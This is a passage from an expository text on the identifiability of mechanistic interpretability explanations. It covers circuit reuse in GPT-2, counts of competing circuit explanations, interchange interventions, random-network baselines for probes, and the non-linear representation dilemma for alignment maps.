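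The two tasks also seem to share fewer individual heads in larger models. In a preliminary comparison of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the prediction in each task, the tasks shared five heads in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Many of the important heads still copied words, so the two tasks may use the same kind of step even where they use different heads. This would be evidence for a common algorithm, but not an example of one part serving several readers.

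Later researchers also found partial reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, who changed the wording of the names task and found that the model reused the circuit with additional connections. The 2026 paper warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

The 2026 paper also tests whether heads chosen for a symbolic task affect a version of the task in ordinary language, and compares them with the same number of heads chosen using ordinary language. If the heads from the symbolic task have the expected effect, this supports partial reuse. However, both versions require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or might only help to turn a finished result into an answer. The paper acknowledges that its comparison does not separate these possibilities. Researchers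 could reduce the problem by using two tasks that need the same evidence but different kinds of answer.

### Shared arithmetic

Addition is a natural place to look for reuse, because the same sums occur in many kinds of text. Suppose a part of a language model supplies the final digit 5 whenever the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The model could use this part to add prices of 26 and 49 euros, or to work out when someone born in 1986 turns 39. If one person said that the part adds prices and another that it adds years, they would not be describing two functions in the sense of Definition 3, because the digits and the pairs of inputs and outputs are the same in both descriptions. The descriptions differ only in what the numbers count.

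A model may also have to add numbers written as digits or as words. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, de Varda and colleagues (2026) study whether the overlap between the circuits for these formats helps predict how accurately a model does arithmetic. If it does, researchers could measure overlap to anticipate where a model will make mistakes.

Even if both formats used exactly the same heads, those heads might compute a different function in each, since a unit like M can compute AND or OR with the same weights. To distinguish one function with several uses from context-dependent use, researchers would have to compare what the shared heads do with the same pair of numbers in each format. For example, they could copy the heads' activations from a sum written in digits into one written in words and check whether the answer changes to match the copied sum.

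## How many algorithms fit one trained network

To add two decimal numbers, a computer converts them to binary, adds the binary numbers and converts the result back. Pruss (2020), in *Swapping ones and zeroes*, points out that exchanging 0 and 1 inside the machine gives a different series of steps. Here is 2 + 3 on a machine with eight binary digits:

| Step | High voltage as 1 | Low voltage as 1 |
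|---|---|---|
| Convert 2 | 00000010 | 11111101 |
| Convert 3 | 00000011 | 11111100 |
| Combine them | 00000101 | 11111010 |
| Convert back | 5 | 5 |

In the last column, the converters use an inverted code, and the circuit between them performs an operation that Pruss calls inv-add. If we read the digits as ordinary binary, the circuit combines 253 and 252 into 250. Inv-add therefore adds two numbers, adds 1, and drops whatever doesn't fit into eight binary digits.

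The decimal inputs and outputs have the same labels in both columns, so the machine clearly adds, and the two descriptions differ only in the algorithm. But the circuit in the middle has its own inputs and outputs, so whether it computes add or inv-add is a question about functions, like whether gate G computes AND or OR. An inner layer of a neural network also has its own inputs and outputs, which are intermediate steps in the whole computation. If it is unclear which function the layer computes, it is therefore also unclear which algorithm the network uses.

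Pruss notes that people normally settle such questions by asking what the programmers intended. He then imagines an eccentric engineer who builds a calculator without ever deciding which voltage means 1. Trained networks resemble that calculator, since nobody chose a code for their hidden units. Unlike with the calculator, it may also be unclear which units matter and which steps they carry out.

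### Two ways to look for an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues divide the methods of mechanistic interpretability into two strategies. Researchers using the "where-then-what" strategy find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what its parts do. Those using "what-then-where" start with a candidate algorithm, then search the network for units that could hold the algorithm's intermediate results.

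The first strategy tests whether the circuit has zero error and whether the researcher's reading of it is consistent. A reading is consistent if two ways of finding a gate's value always agree. One is to translate the activations of earlier units into 0s and 1s and apply the proposed logic gate. The other is to run the network and translate the activation of the unit that is supposed to be the gate. The second strategy instead uses interchange interventions.

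### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a source and a base. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of the units under test, then runs it on the base with those units set to the recorded values. The researcher makes the corresponding replacement in the candidate algorithm and checks whether its output matches the network's. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the outputs match.

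In the toy network, for example, the XOR unit computes P − 2Q, and outputs above 0.5 count as 1. The candidate algorithm is the or/and method, which outputs 1 if "A or B" is 1 and "A and B" is 0. The claim to test is that Q holds the result of "A and B". With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, Q changes from 0 to 1 while P stays at 1. The network's output becomes −1, which counts as 0. The same change in the algorithm leaves "A or B" at 1 and sets "A and B" to 1, so the algorithm also outputs 0.

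There are 16 pairs of base and source. The table compares this claim with the claim that P holds "A and B", with activations above 1.5 counting as 1:

| Base | Agreement if Q holds AND | Agreement if P holds AND |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0, 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 1, 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **IIA** | **16/16 = 1** | **6/16 = 0.375** |

A probe with that cut-off could read AND from P without error, but the low IIA shows that the XOR unit doesn't use P that way.

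Taking the new values from another input matters because a common alternative, setting units to zero, can be misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

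A perfect IIA does not rule out other algorithms. Another candidate is that the toy network counts the 1s and checks whether the count is one, with P and Q together holding the count. Replacing both units replaces everything the XOR unit receives, so the output is always the right one for the source, as this algorithm predicts, and its IIA is also 1. The two descriptions are compatible because the count determines both OR and AND, but we could not have detected a conflict from their scores. IIA also depends on which translations from activations to variables the researcher allows, and sufficiently flexible translations can succeed even on an untrained network.

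### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations pass these tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units and had learned only XOR.

The researchers first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 with zero error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each as sets of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. For the other strategy, the researchers tried only two candidate algorithms, and both fitted. They found 159 ways of placing these algorithms on the network's units with an IIA of 1, even after leaving out any placement contained in another.

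Incomplete training does not explain these numbers. Similar networks trained to a much lower error had about as many circuits and readings, although slightly fewer algorithms fitted them. Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the researchers searched only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network.

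They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and a single output. They searched only the part from the first three-unit layer to the output, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. Any circuit that works for the earlier part can be combined with any of these, so the full network also has at least 3,209 circuits. This is limited evidence about the effect of size, because the network's narrow end was much like their small networks, and all the circuits they counted were in that end.

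### How different are these explanations?

Counts like these depend on when two explanations are considered different. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Adding one harmless connection to a circuit therefore produces a second circuit that is counted separately, so a network can have many circuits without having many algorithms.

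A second XOR network had 59 circuits and 114,230 readings. One of these circuits has 24 readings. One hidden unit computes NAND in half of them and NOR in the other half, depending on whether the boundary between 0 and 1 is at an activation of about 0 or about 0.32. This is regrouping at the unit's output, as with the two cut-offs for unit P.

Méloux and colleagues counted the 24 readings with the labels 0 and 1 fixed by convention, deliberately leaving out any that differ only by exchanging the two. The circuit has four inner units. If each could have either label, every reading would have 16 versions, and the total would rise from 24 to 384.

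The algorithm-first results for the same network look more orderly. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted, in 12 placements altogether. In all 12, the same unit in the first hidden layer holds AND or its opposite, and only the other two units in that layer ever hold OR or its opposite. Two of the four formulas are the pair from the first section that differ only in that their intermediate results are inverted, so this part of the study did not completely exclude relabelling. The other two formulas use OR twice.

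This network seems to compute AND and OR and compare them. The open questions are mostly which labels to use and which of two similar units to credit with OR. The interventions also seem to have been a stricter test than consistency, because no unit changed from an AND-type gate in one placement to an OR-type gate in another.

### Do more readers narrow the choice?

Each reader of a hidden layer might limit what the layer can be doing. Méloux and colleagues tested this with the networks from the first section that learned between one and six gates at once. The average number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that.

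The toy network suggests how a second reader could have this effect. For XOR alone, two hidden units could compute "A and not B" and "B and not A", and the output unit could add them. But an AND unit could not use those hidden units, because both are 0 for (0, 0) and for (1, 1). Adding an AND reader of the same two units therefore rules out the "and not" method, while the or/and method still works.

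This argument concerns which algorithms training can produce, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of finished networks. They expected that a network with more tasks would use its activations more efficiently and perhaps use a smaller part of itself for each task. If so, the number of explanations may have fallen because the networks had less spare capacity, rather than because they had more readers. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by widening the hidden layers as they add gates.

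The search also treated each gate separately, so a shared unit could count as OR in the explanation of one gate and as AND in the explanation of another. Requiring each shared unit to have the same interpretation for every gate would presumably leave fewer explanations. But it would not rule out relabelling, because someone could still describe Q as NAND and all its readers as working with NAND, however many readers there are.

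### Two pathways that each suffice

Several circuits can pass the same test partly because networks often contain redundant parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. The input, X, is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output, Y, is 1 if A or B is 1. A candidate circuit can contain A, B, both or neither, and any unit outside the circuit is set to 0.

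| | Y on ordinary inputs | Y when X = 0 and someone sets A to 1 | Y when X = 0 and someone sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | same as X | 1 | 0 |
| B only | same as X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | same as X | 1 | 1 |
| **Full network** | **same as X** | **1** | **1** |

Three of the circuits match the full network on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between A and B. No rule that treats the two units alike can break this tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

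Intervening on single units identifies a unique circuit. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly every time. These are interchange interventions because they give a unit the value it has on the other input. The correct circuit is larger than the two that tied, so choosing the smallest would have been a mistake.

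The answer is unique only if we disregard relabelling. Suppose someone swaps the labels 0 and 1 on A and B but not on X and Y. A and B then each invert X, and the output unit computes NAND instead of OR. This description predicts every intervention as well as the original. *Dead Salmons* allows for such cases by letting researchers specify in advance which differences between explanations to ignore.

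In this example, the interventions that will separate the pathways are obvious. In a large network, a redundant pathway may matter only in some contexts, and *Dead Salmons* describes finding the right interventions as an open problem.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether more than one performs the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked this in GPT-2 using the names task described earlier, in which a model has to continue a sentence such as "Robert gave a ring to". They searched for a small set of connections that could perform the task with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both always ranked the right name above the wrong one.

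After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful, but that researchers should stop treating any one of them as *the* mechanism for a task.

Their results are also evidence that the circuits share a common core. A circuit of only the 11 shared connections favored the right name more than 90% of the time, and a circuit of only three of them did so 86.7% of the time. When the researchers excluded those three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They found good circuits without the three connections only by splitting the task by the order of the names. The 20 circuits may therefore differ mainly in parts that contribute little.

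Another concern is that choosing among more than 32,000 connections is itself a kind of training, which could assemble a circuit that the model doesn't normally use. Chen and colleagues believe that their circuits are active in normal operation. But when they used a related search method, the circuits were much more alike under a more demanding goal. The least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when the search rewarded only the right choice of name, and 34% when it had to reproduce the model's full set of predictions.

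Different circuits may also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence of words, and only word frequency varied. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, and so did circuits found by repeating the search at the same frequency.

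These differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most frequency groups shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between rare and common words.

Tests that find no difference may be too weak, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair. The tests detected the difference in six models that used different parts for the two rules. This makes the main result more convincing, although they did not check for differences between word positions or between features within a component.

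With larger components and interchange interventions, the choice can be much narrower. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the names task. They tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point. Exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient in each of the five models, but no pair was sufficient in GPT-2 small.

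This does not contradict Chen et al. Two heads that carry the answer are only part of a circuit, and a model might have many ways of supplying their inputs. He et al. also confirmed 220 of 223 claims about models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, while controlling the risk of error. But some claims about a mechanism can be true even if the mechanism is not unique. For instance, a claim that two heads are enough could be true of several different pairs.

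Yavuz found more alternatives among individual neurons. Yavuz gave three models two-step questions. One question led from *The Lion King* to Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Across all the questions, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

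Such alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its answer, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. This is only suggestive, because the samples were small and Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing the results for one of the models.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a network, and more than one can do that. They cite a dispute about a method that searches combinations of units for the variables of an algorithm. Critics objected that changing such a combination can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the explanation may misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied partly that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the network's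 behaviour. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Whether the pragmatic reply works depends on what people want to do. In the two-pathway network, the circuit with only A predicts every ordinary output. But if an engineer relied on that circuit and disabled A to keep the output at 0, the output would not change, because B would still copy the input. Anyone who wants to edit a network needs an explanation that also predicts the effects of editing it, and this requirement rules out many of the alternatives.

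Realists think that a network runs one particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. *Dead Salmons* favours the pragmatic view, but argues that realists have their own reason to care about uniqueness, because they cannot claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out. When several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than picking one arbitrarily.

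Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, as realists might hope it will. They ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more unit. They suggest stricter criteria instead, such as requiring researchers to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

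Stricter criteria are reasonable when the explanations make different predictions about some intervention, because the problem is then underdetermination, which a better experiment can reduce. But swapping the labels 0 and 1 at a hidden unit, and adjusting the description of its neighbours to match, changes no prediction. Realists could treat the two descriptions as the same algorithm, so that add and inv-add would be one method written in two codes. They would then have to give up the idea that there is a further fact about whether a hidden unit such as Q really computes AND or NAND.

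## Readings that succeed even on untrained networks

Every test in the previous section relied on a translation from activations to the variables of an algorithm. A very flexible translation can detect more in a network, but it may also succeed on a network with random weights. If it does, its success on a trained network is weak evidence about what training produced.

### Does a rock compute everything?

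This problem first arose in philosophy. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that any physical object computes anything if the mapping from physical to computational states is free enough. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel reconstructs the argument from the assumption that a system runs a computation whenever someone can label its physical states so that they follow one another as the computation's states do.

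A rock warming in the sun passes through many physical states. Here are four of them, labelled to match two different machines:

| Moment | Rock's state | As an alternator | As a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ | A | A |
| 2 | r₂ | B | B |
| 3 | r₃ | A | C |
| 4 | r₄ | B | A |

The alternator switches between A and B, while the counter cycles through A, B and C. The rock's states can be labelled to match both, because the labelling requires only enough distinct states, and a rock has a great many.

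If the argument works, it undermines computational explanations. Selection sort takes time proportional to n² to sort n numbers, while mergesort takes time proportional to n log n. If a laptop uses every method at once, we can't explain its sorting speed by saying which one it uses.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a mapping must also hold for inputs that did not occur. A laptop that sorted one list correctly would also have sorted a different list correctly. The table gives no labels for the states the rock would have passed through if a cloud had covered the sun, so it doesn't describe a working counter.

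This reply rules out the table but not every suspicious mapping. Suppose a device stores two digits and later looks up their XOR in a list. Its stored record differs for each of the four inputs, so someone could group the records to represent "A and B", "A and not B", or any other intermediate result, and each grouping would hold for every possible input. Chalmers therefore also required separate parts of a computation's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. In this device, no single part holds "A and B", because one part stores the first digit and another stores the second.

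Curtis-Trudel answers differently, accepting that every system runs every computation but denying that this makes the descriptions empty, and compares computation to counting. Gottlob Frege pointed out that a pile of playing cards has no number until someone says what to count, since the same pile is one pack and 52 cards, yet nobody concludes that counting is trivial. Similarly, once an engineer has decided to treat about 0 volts as 0 and 2 to 3 volts as 1, whether a circuit computes AND is an empirical question.

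This answer requires a reason for the labelling other than the result it gives. Engineers have one, because they build circuits to keep those two voltage ranges apart. Neuroscientists can prefer groupings that respect known brain structures, and Fresco and colleagues make a similar demand when they treat a grounding function as a hypothesis about the device. Putnam's recipe constructs a new labelling for each machine he wants to find in the rock. Some interpretability methods are worryingly similar to his recipe, since they train the translation until it fits the proposed algorithm.

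### How a probe can supply the computation

A probe's training can add a computation that the network lacks. Consider two ReLU units with arbitrary, untrained weights:

S = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂)

T = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)

| Digits | S | T | 2S + 3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A probe that computes 2S + 3T and applies a cut-off of 5.5 gets XOR right every time. The layer contributes to this, because no weighted sum of the digits themselves would work, but nobody trained it to help with XOR. If the weights had been 3, 2, 1 and 2, neither sum would ever have been negative, the ReLUs would have changed nothing, and every probe of this kind would have failed. A wide random layer is more likely to contain a useful combination because it has many units.

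It therefore matters which readers we allow. Ordinary information theory allows all of them, and by its measure no layer can contain more information about XOR than the two digits do. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a chosen family of readers, V:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the activations and Y is the property to predict. H_V(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, left by the best reader in the family when it receives X. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty left by the best reader that receives nothing.

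Suppose the four pairs of digits are equally common, and V contains readers that take a weighted sum and turn it into a probability. The best such reader of the digits assigns a probability of one half to XOR being 1 every time, so the digits contain 0 bits of usable information about XOR. The layer with P and Q contains the full 1 bit. This matches the intuition that the layer did part of the computation, even though it created no information in the ordinary sense.

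But the layer with S and T also contains the full 1 bit. Usable information measures what a certain kind of reader could extract, so it gives a useful arrangement the same score whether training produced it or it arose by chance.

A probe might also store the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a part-of-speech probe, the control task gives each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always belong to class 7 and "run" to class 2. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by learning each word's label separately. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 96% on parts of speech and 90% on the random labels would have a selectivity of 6 percentage points.

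Low selectivity means that the probe has enough capacity to do well without much help from the network. Its accuracy is then weak evidence that the network has information about parts of speech, although the network may still have it. Even high selectivity does not establish that training put the information there. To test that, researchers have to keep the task and change the network.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

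In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of places they tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. It recommends repeating an entire analysis on networks with random weights and calculating

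p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The first test used BERT, an early language model from Google, and film reviews from IMDb. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over the words in each of 1,000 sentences, then trained a linear probe on those averages to predict whether the review was positive or negative. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies.

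This result is easier to explain than the salmon result. An average of random word vectors still carries some information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "terrible" often indicates a negative review. So the result does not mean that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The later layers also did increasingly well relative to the random copies, and a larger study might have found a difference. But comparing the probes only with guessing would have greatly overstated what the trained layers contributed.

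In a test on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers scored significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, since a word's initial vector already contains much of it and random layers preserve some of it.

For the third test, the researchers trained probes on a 160-million-parameter Pythia language model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they randomised the attention and MLP blocks but kept the trained word vectors. Probes on those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After all the random blocks, the figure fell to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model beat this baseline by about 25 standard deviations.

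*Dead Salmons* concludes that the model learns to encode location beyond what the word vectors already contain. The comparison with random blocks can't establish this alone, because a trained layer that only preserved the word vectors' 45% would also beat the random blocks' 38%. Comparing the trained layer with the word vectors would test the claim better. Random blocks are the right baseline for testing whether training helps the model keep or build a linear code for location.

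### What a reader extracts and what the network uses

Even if a probe does better on a trained model than on any untrained network, the model may not use the information the probe finds. A model might answer correctly that Oslo is further north than Rome because it compares their latitudes, or because it learned from sentences that compare the two cities. A latitude probe could succeed in both cases. A method called amnesic probing can distinguish them by removing the latitude information and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

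The distinction is harder to maintain when the reader is a language model. Some methods feed one model's activations to a second model, a decoder, which describes them in words. Suppose an activation encodes France and nothing else. If a researcher asks the decoder which capital the activation represents, it may answer "Paris" because its own training linked Paris to France. The answer looks like a description of the first model's state, but the decoder supplied the step from France to Paris.

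A researcher could check for this by training only the first model on a false fact, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. If the decoder then answered "Lyon", it would be using information from the activations, but if it answered "Paris", it would be relying on its own knowledge. The researcher could also give the decoder the original text instead of the activations. If its descriptions were just as good, they would be evidence about the text and not about how the first model processes it. The random baseline applies here too, since the input words can still be identified from an untrained model's activations.

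### Alignment maps

Interchange interventions seem to avoid these difficulties, because the researcher changes the network and observes the result. But a variable of the algorithm may not correspond to particular units. It may be spread across a whole layer, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible translation from the layer's activations to a new list of numbers. The intervention then has three steps:

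1. Translate the activations for the base input and the source input.
2. In the base's list, replace the numbers assigned to the variable with those from the source's list.
3. Translate the result back into activations and let the rest of the network run.

The simplest map leaves the activations as they are, so that each variable has its own units. A linear map lets each variable have its own directions. A non-linear map can bend and rearrange the space of activations. In a method called distributed alignment search, a researcher trains the map so that the network's output after each intervention agrees with the algorithm's.

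Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for every algorithm that solves the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
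- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one set of activations that produces it.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the important one. The toy network violates it because (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same activations, and this ruled out the "and not" method. No method can be ruled out this way in a network that never discards information about its input. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies this assumption with probability 1, if one ignores numerical rounding.

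### How the proof works

Suppose a layer gives four different sets of activations for the four pairs of digits, and the network computes XOR. The alignment map can translate them into these codes:

| Digits | Code |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | (2, 2) |
| 1, 0 | (3, 3) |
| 1, 1 | (4, 4) |

Either number in a code identifies the input completely, so we can let the first number stand for any variable we like. If it stands for "A and B", then 4 means true and the other values mean false. If it stands for "A or B", only 1 means false.

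Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first number gives the code (4, 2), which no input produces. Under the or/and method, the correct output depends on which variable the first number holds. If it holds "A and B", the intervention makes both intermediate results true, so the output should be 0. If it holds "A or B", that result was already true and "A and B" stays false, so the output should be 1.

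The map can produce either answer by translating (4, 2) back into unused activations for which the later layers output the required digit. One can choose activations in the same way for each of the 12 mixed codes like this. The resulting map passes every test because it contains a list of the algorithm's answers.

The general proof repeats this layer by layer. With countably many inputs, only countably many activations and mixed codes can arise, including those that follow from interventions in earlier layers. There are uncountably many real numbers, so the map always has enough distinct codes. When one answer clearly has the highest score, small changes to a layer's activations don't change the answer. Each answer therefore has uncountably many activations that produce it, and the map can always send the mixed codes to unused ones. The spare unit in each layer stores a record of earlier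 steps.

This theorem proves that a map exists, but not that a researcher could find it. The map in the proof requires complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and numbers of unlimited precision. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting, so they also tested whether ordinary training finds maps that fit too well to be informative.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

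Sutter and colleagues first used a task in which a network receives four short lists of numbers. It has to say whether comparing the first list with the second gives the same result, equal or unequal, as comparing the third with the fourth. Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units each to more than 99% accuracy, then tried to align it with three algorithms. One computes both comparisons and checks whether they agree. Another computes only the first comparison as a separate step. The third copies the first list and does everything else in a single step.

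With linear maps, IIA (the share of interventions after which network and algorithm agree) was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones for the two algorithms that make comparisons first. From this, a researcher might have concluded that the network computes the comparisons early and then merges them. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

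The algorithm that copies the first list is an exception. Its IIA stayed around 50% for every kind of map, about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no task. The activations probably contained the needed information, since Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same activations. A non-linear map reached more than 99% on its training examples when trained on 1,000, but no more than 55% when trained on 1,280,000. The activations for inputs with the same two comparison results were much closer together than those for inputs with different results, which would make the individual lists hard to separate. So a map that has to be learned from many examples is much more constrained than the one in the theorem, and we can learn something about the network from its failures.

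The second task was a version of the names task ("Robert gave a ring to"). The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task.

Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% even on randomly initialised models, at every size. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information.

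The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so it doesn't cover a model that fails the task. Such a model can still match an algorithm that solves the task, because IIA counts only runs with an intervention, and in those runs the map determines the activations that the rest of the model receives. If the source is the same as the base, the intervention replaces each number with itself, the reversible map restores the original activations, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. High IIA together with low ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning that the map is providing the solution.

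The complexity of the map did turn out to be informative. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through its training, in which it began to learn the task at around step 3,000:

| Alignment map | Result during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | nearly perfect from the start |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
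| Linear | close to perfect only at the end |

The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. The information about the names was available from the start, so this suggests that training put it into a form that simpler readers can use.

### Putnam's argument with interventions

Chalmers required mappings to hold for inputs that did not occur. Alignment maps meet this requirement and must also predict what happens when someone changes the system's internal states. The theorem shows that arbitrary mappings can pass even this stricter test, as long as the map may be any reversible function. Like Putnam's mapping, the map in the proof is a list of labels, but it covers the states that interventions produce as well as those that occurred.

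Chalmers's other requirement, separate physical parts for separate parts of the computation, isn't met here either. Researchers assign each variable its own numbers only after the map has rearranged the activations, so the parts are separate in the map's output, not in the network. In the proof, the map first copies all the information about the input into every number and then divides the numbers among the variables.

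The conclusion is still narrower than Putnam's. His argument is meant to show that a rock computes every function, whereas the theorem applies only to networks that already compute the right one. Which algorithm those networks count as implementing then depends on the choice of map. Sufficiently strict limits on the map remove this freedom, so the practical question is which limits researchers can justify.

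### Restricting the maps

Many researchers allow only linear maps. Besides being convenient, this restriction fits how networks compute, because the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, and such sums can easily pick out a property that a linear map can isolate. Linear maps can also distinguish between algorithms. In another task of Sutter and colleagues, the network has to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", which is equivalent to "b and (a or c)". Linear maps fitted the second method better than the first, especially in later layers, where IIA for the first method fell towards 50%.

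But some information is not linear in this sense. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and that some recurrent networks store sequences in non-linear codes. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss such variables. The researcher also cannot use the results to show that networks encode information linearly, because the method assumes it. On the names task, even linear maps sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may supply part of the answer.

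Linear maps also do nothing about relabelling, because reversing the sign of a direction is itself a linear operation.

Researchers could penalize complex maps rather than ban them, accepting a more complex map only if it improves IIA by enough. People who train probes have tried similar ideas, such as plotting accuracy against complexity or counting the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. The results for the names task fit this approach well, since the trained model needs a much simpler map than the random one. The difficulty is deciding how large the penalty should be. If a linear map reaches 90% and an eight-layer map reaches 100%, nothing in the definition of an algorithm determines whether the extra 10 points justify seven more layers. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and say they know of no principled way to resolve it.

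Random baselines at least reveal the worst cases. If a map scores 100% on both the trained and the random model, that score is no evidence about training. *Dead Salmons* points out that the baselines need not take much compute, because 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Alternatives include randomising a single block, shuffling the labels or rotating a layer's activations at random.

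The baseline has to suit the reader, however. A random rotation affects a map that works with individual units, but a linear map can learn to undo it. Random networks are also easy to beat, and beating them suggests only that the trained network contains something relevant to the task. For evidence that it runs the proposed algorithm, researchers need to give competing algorithms the same kind of map and the same amount of training, and then compare their scores.

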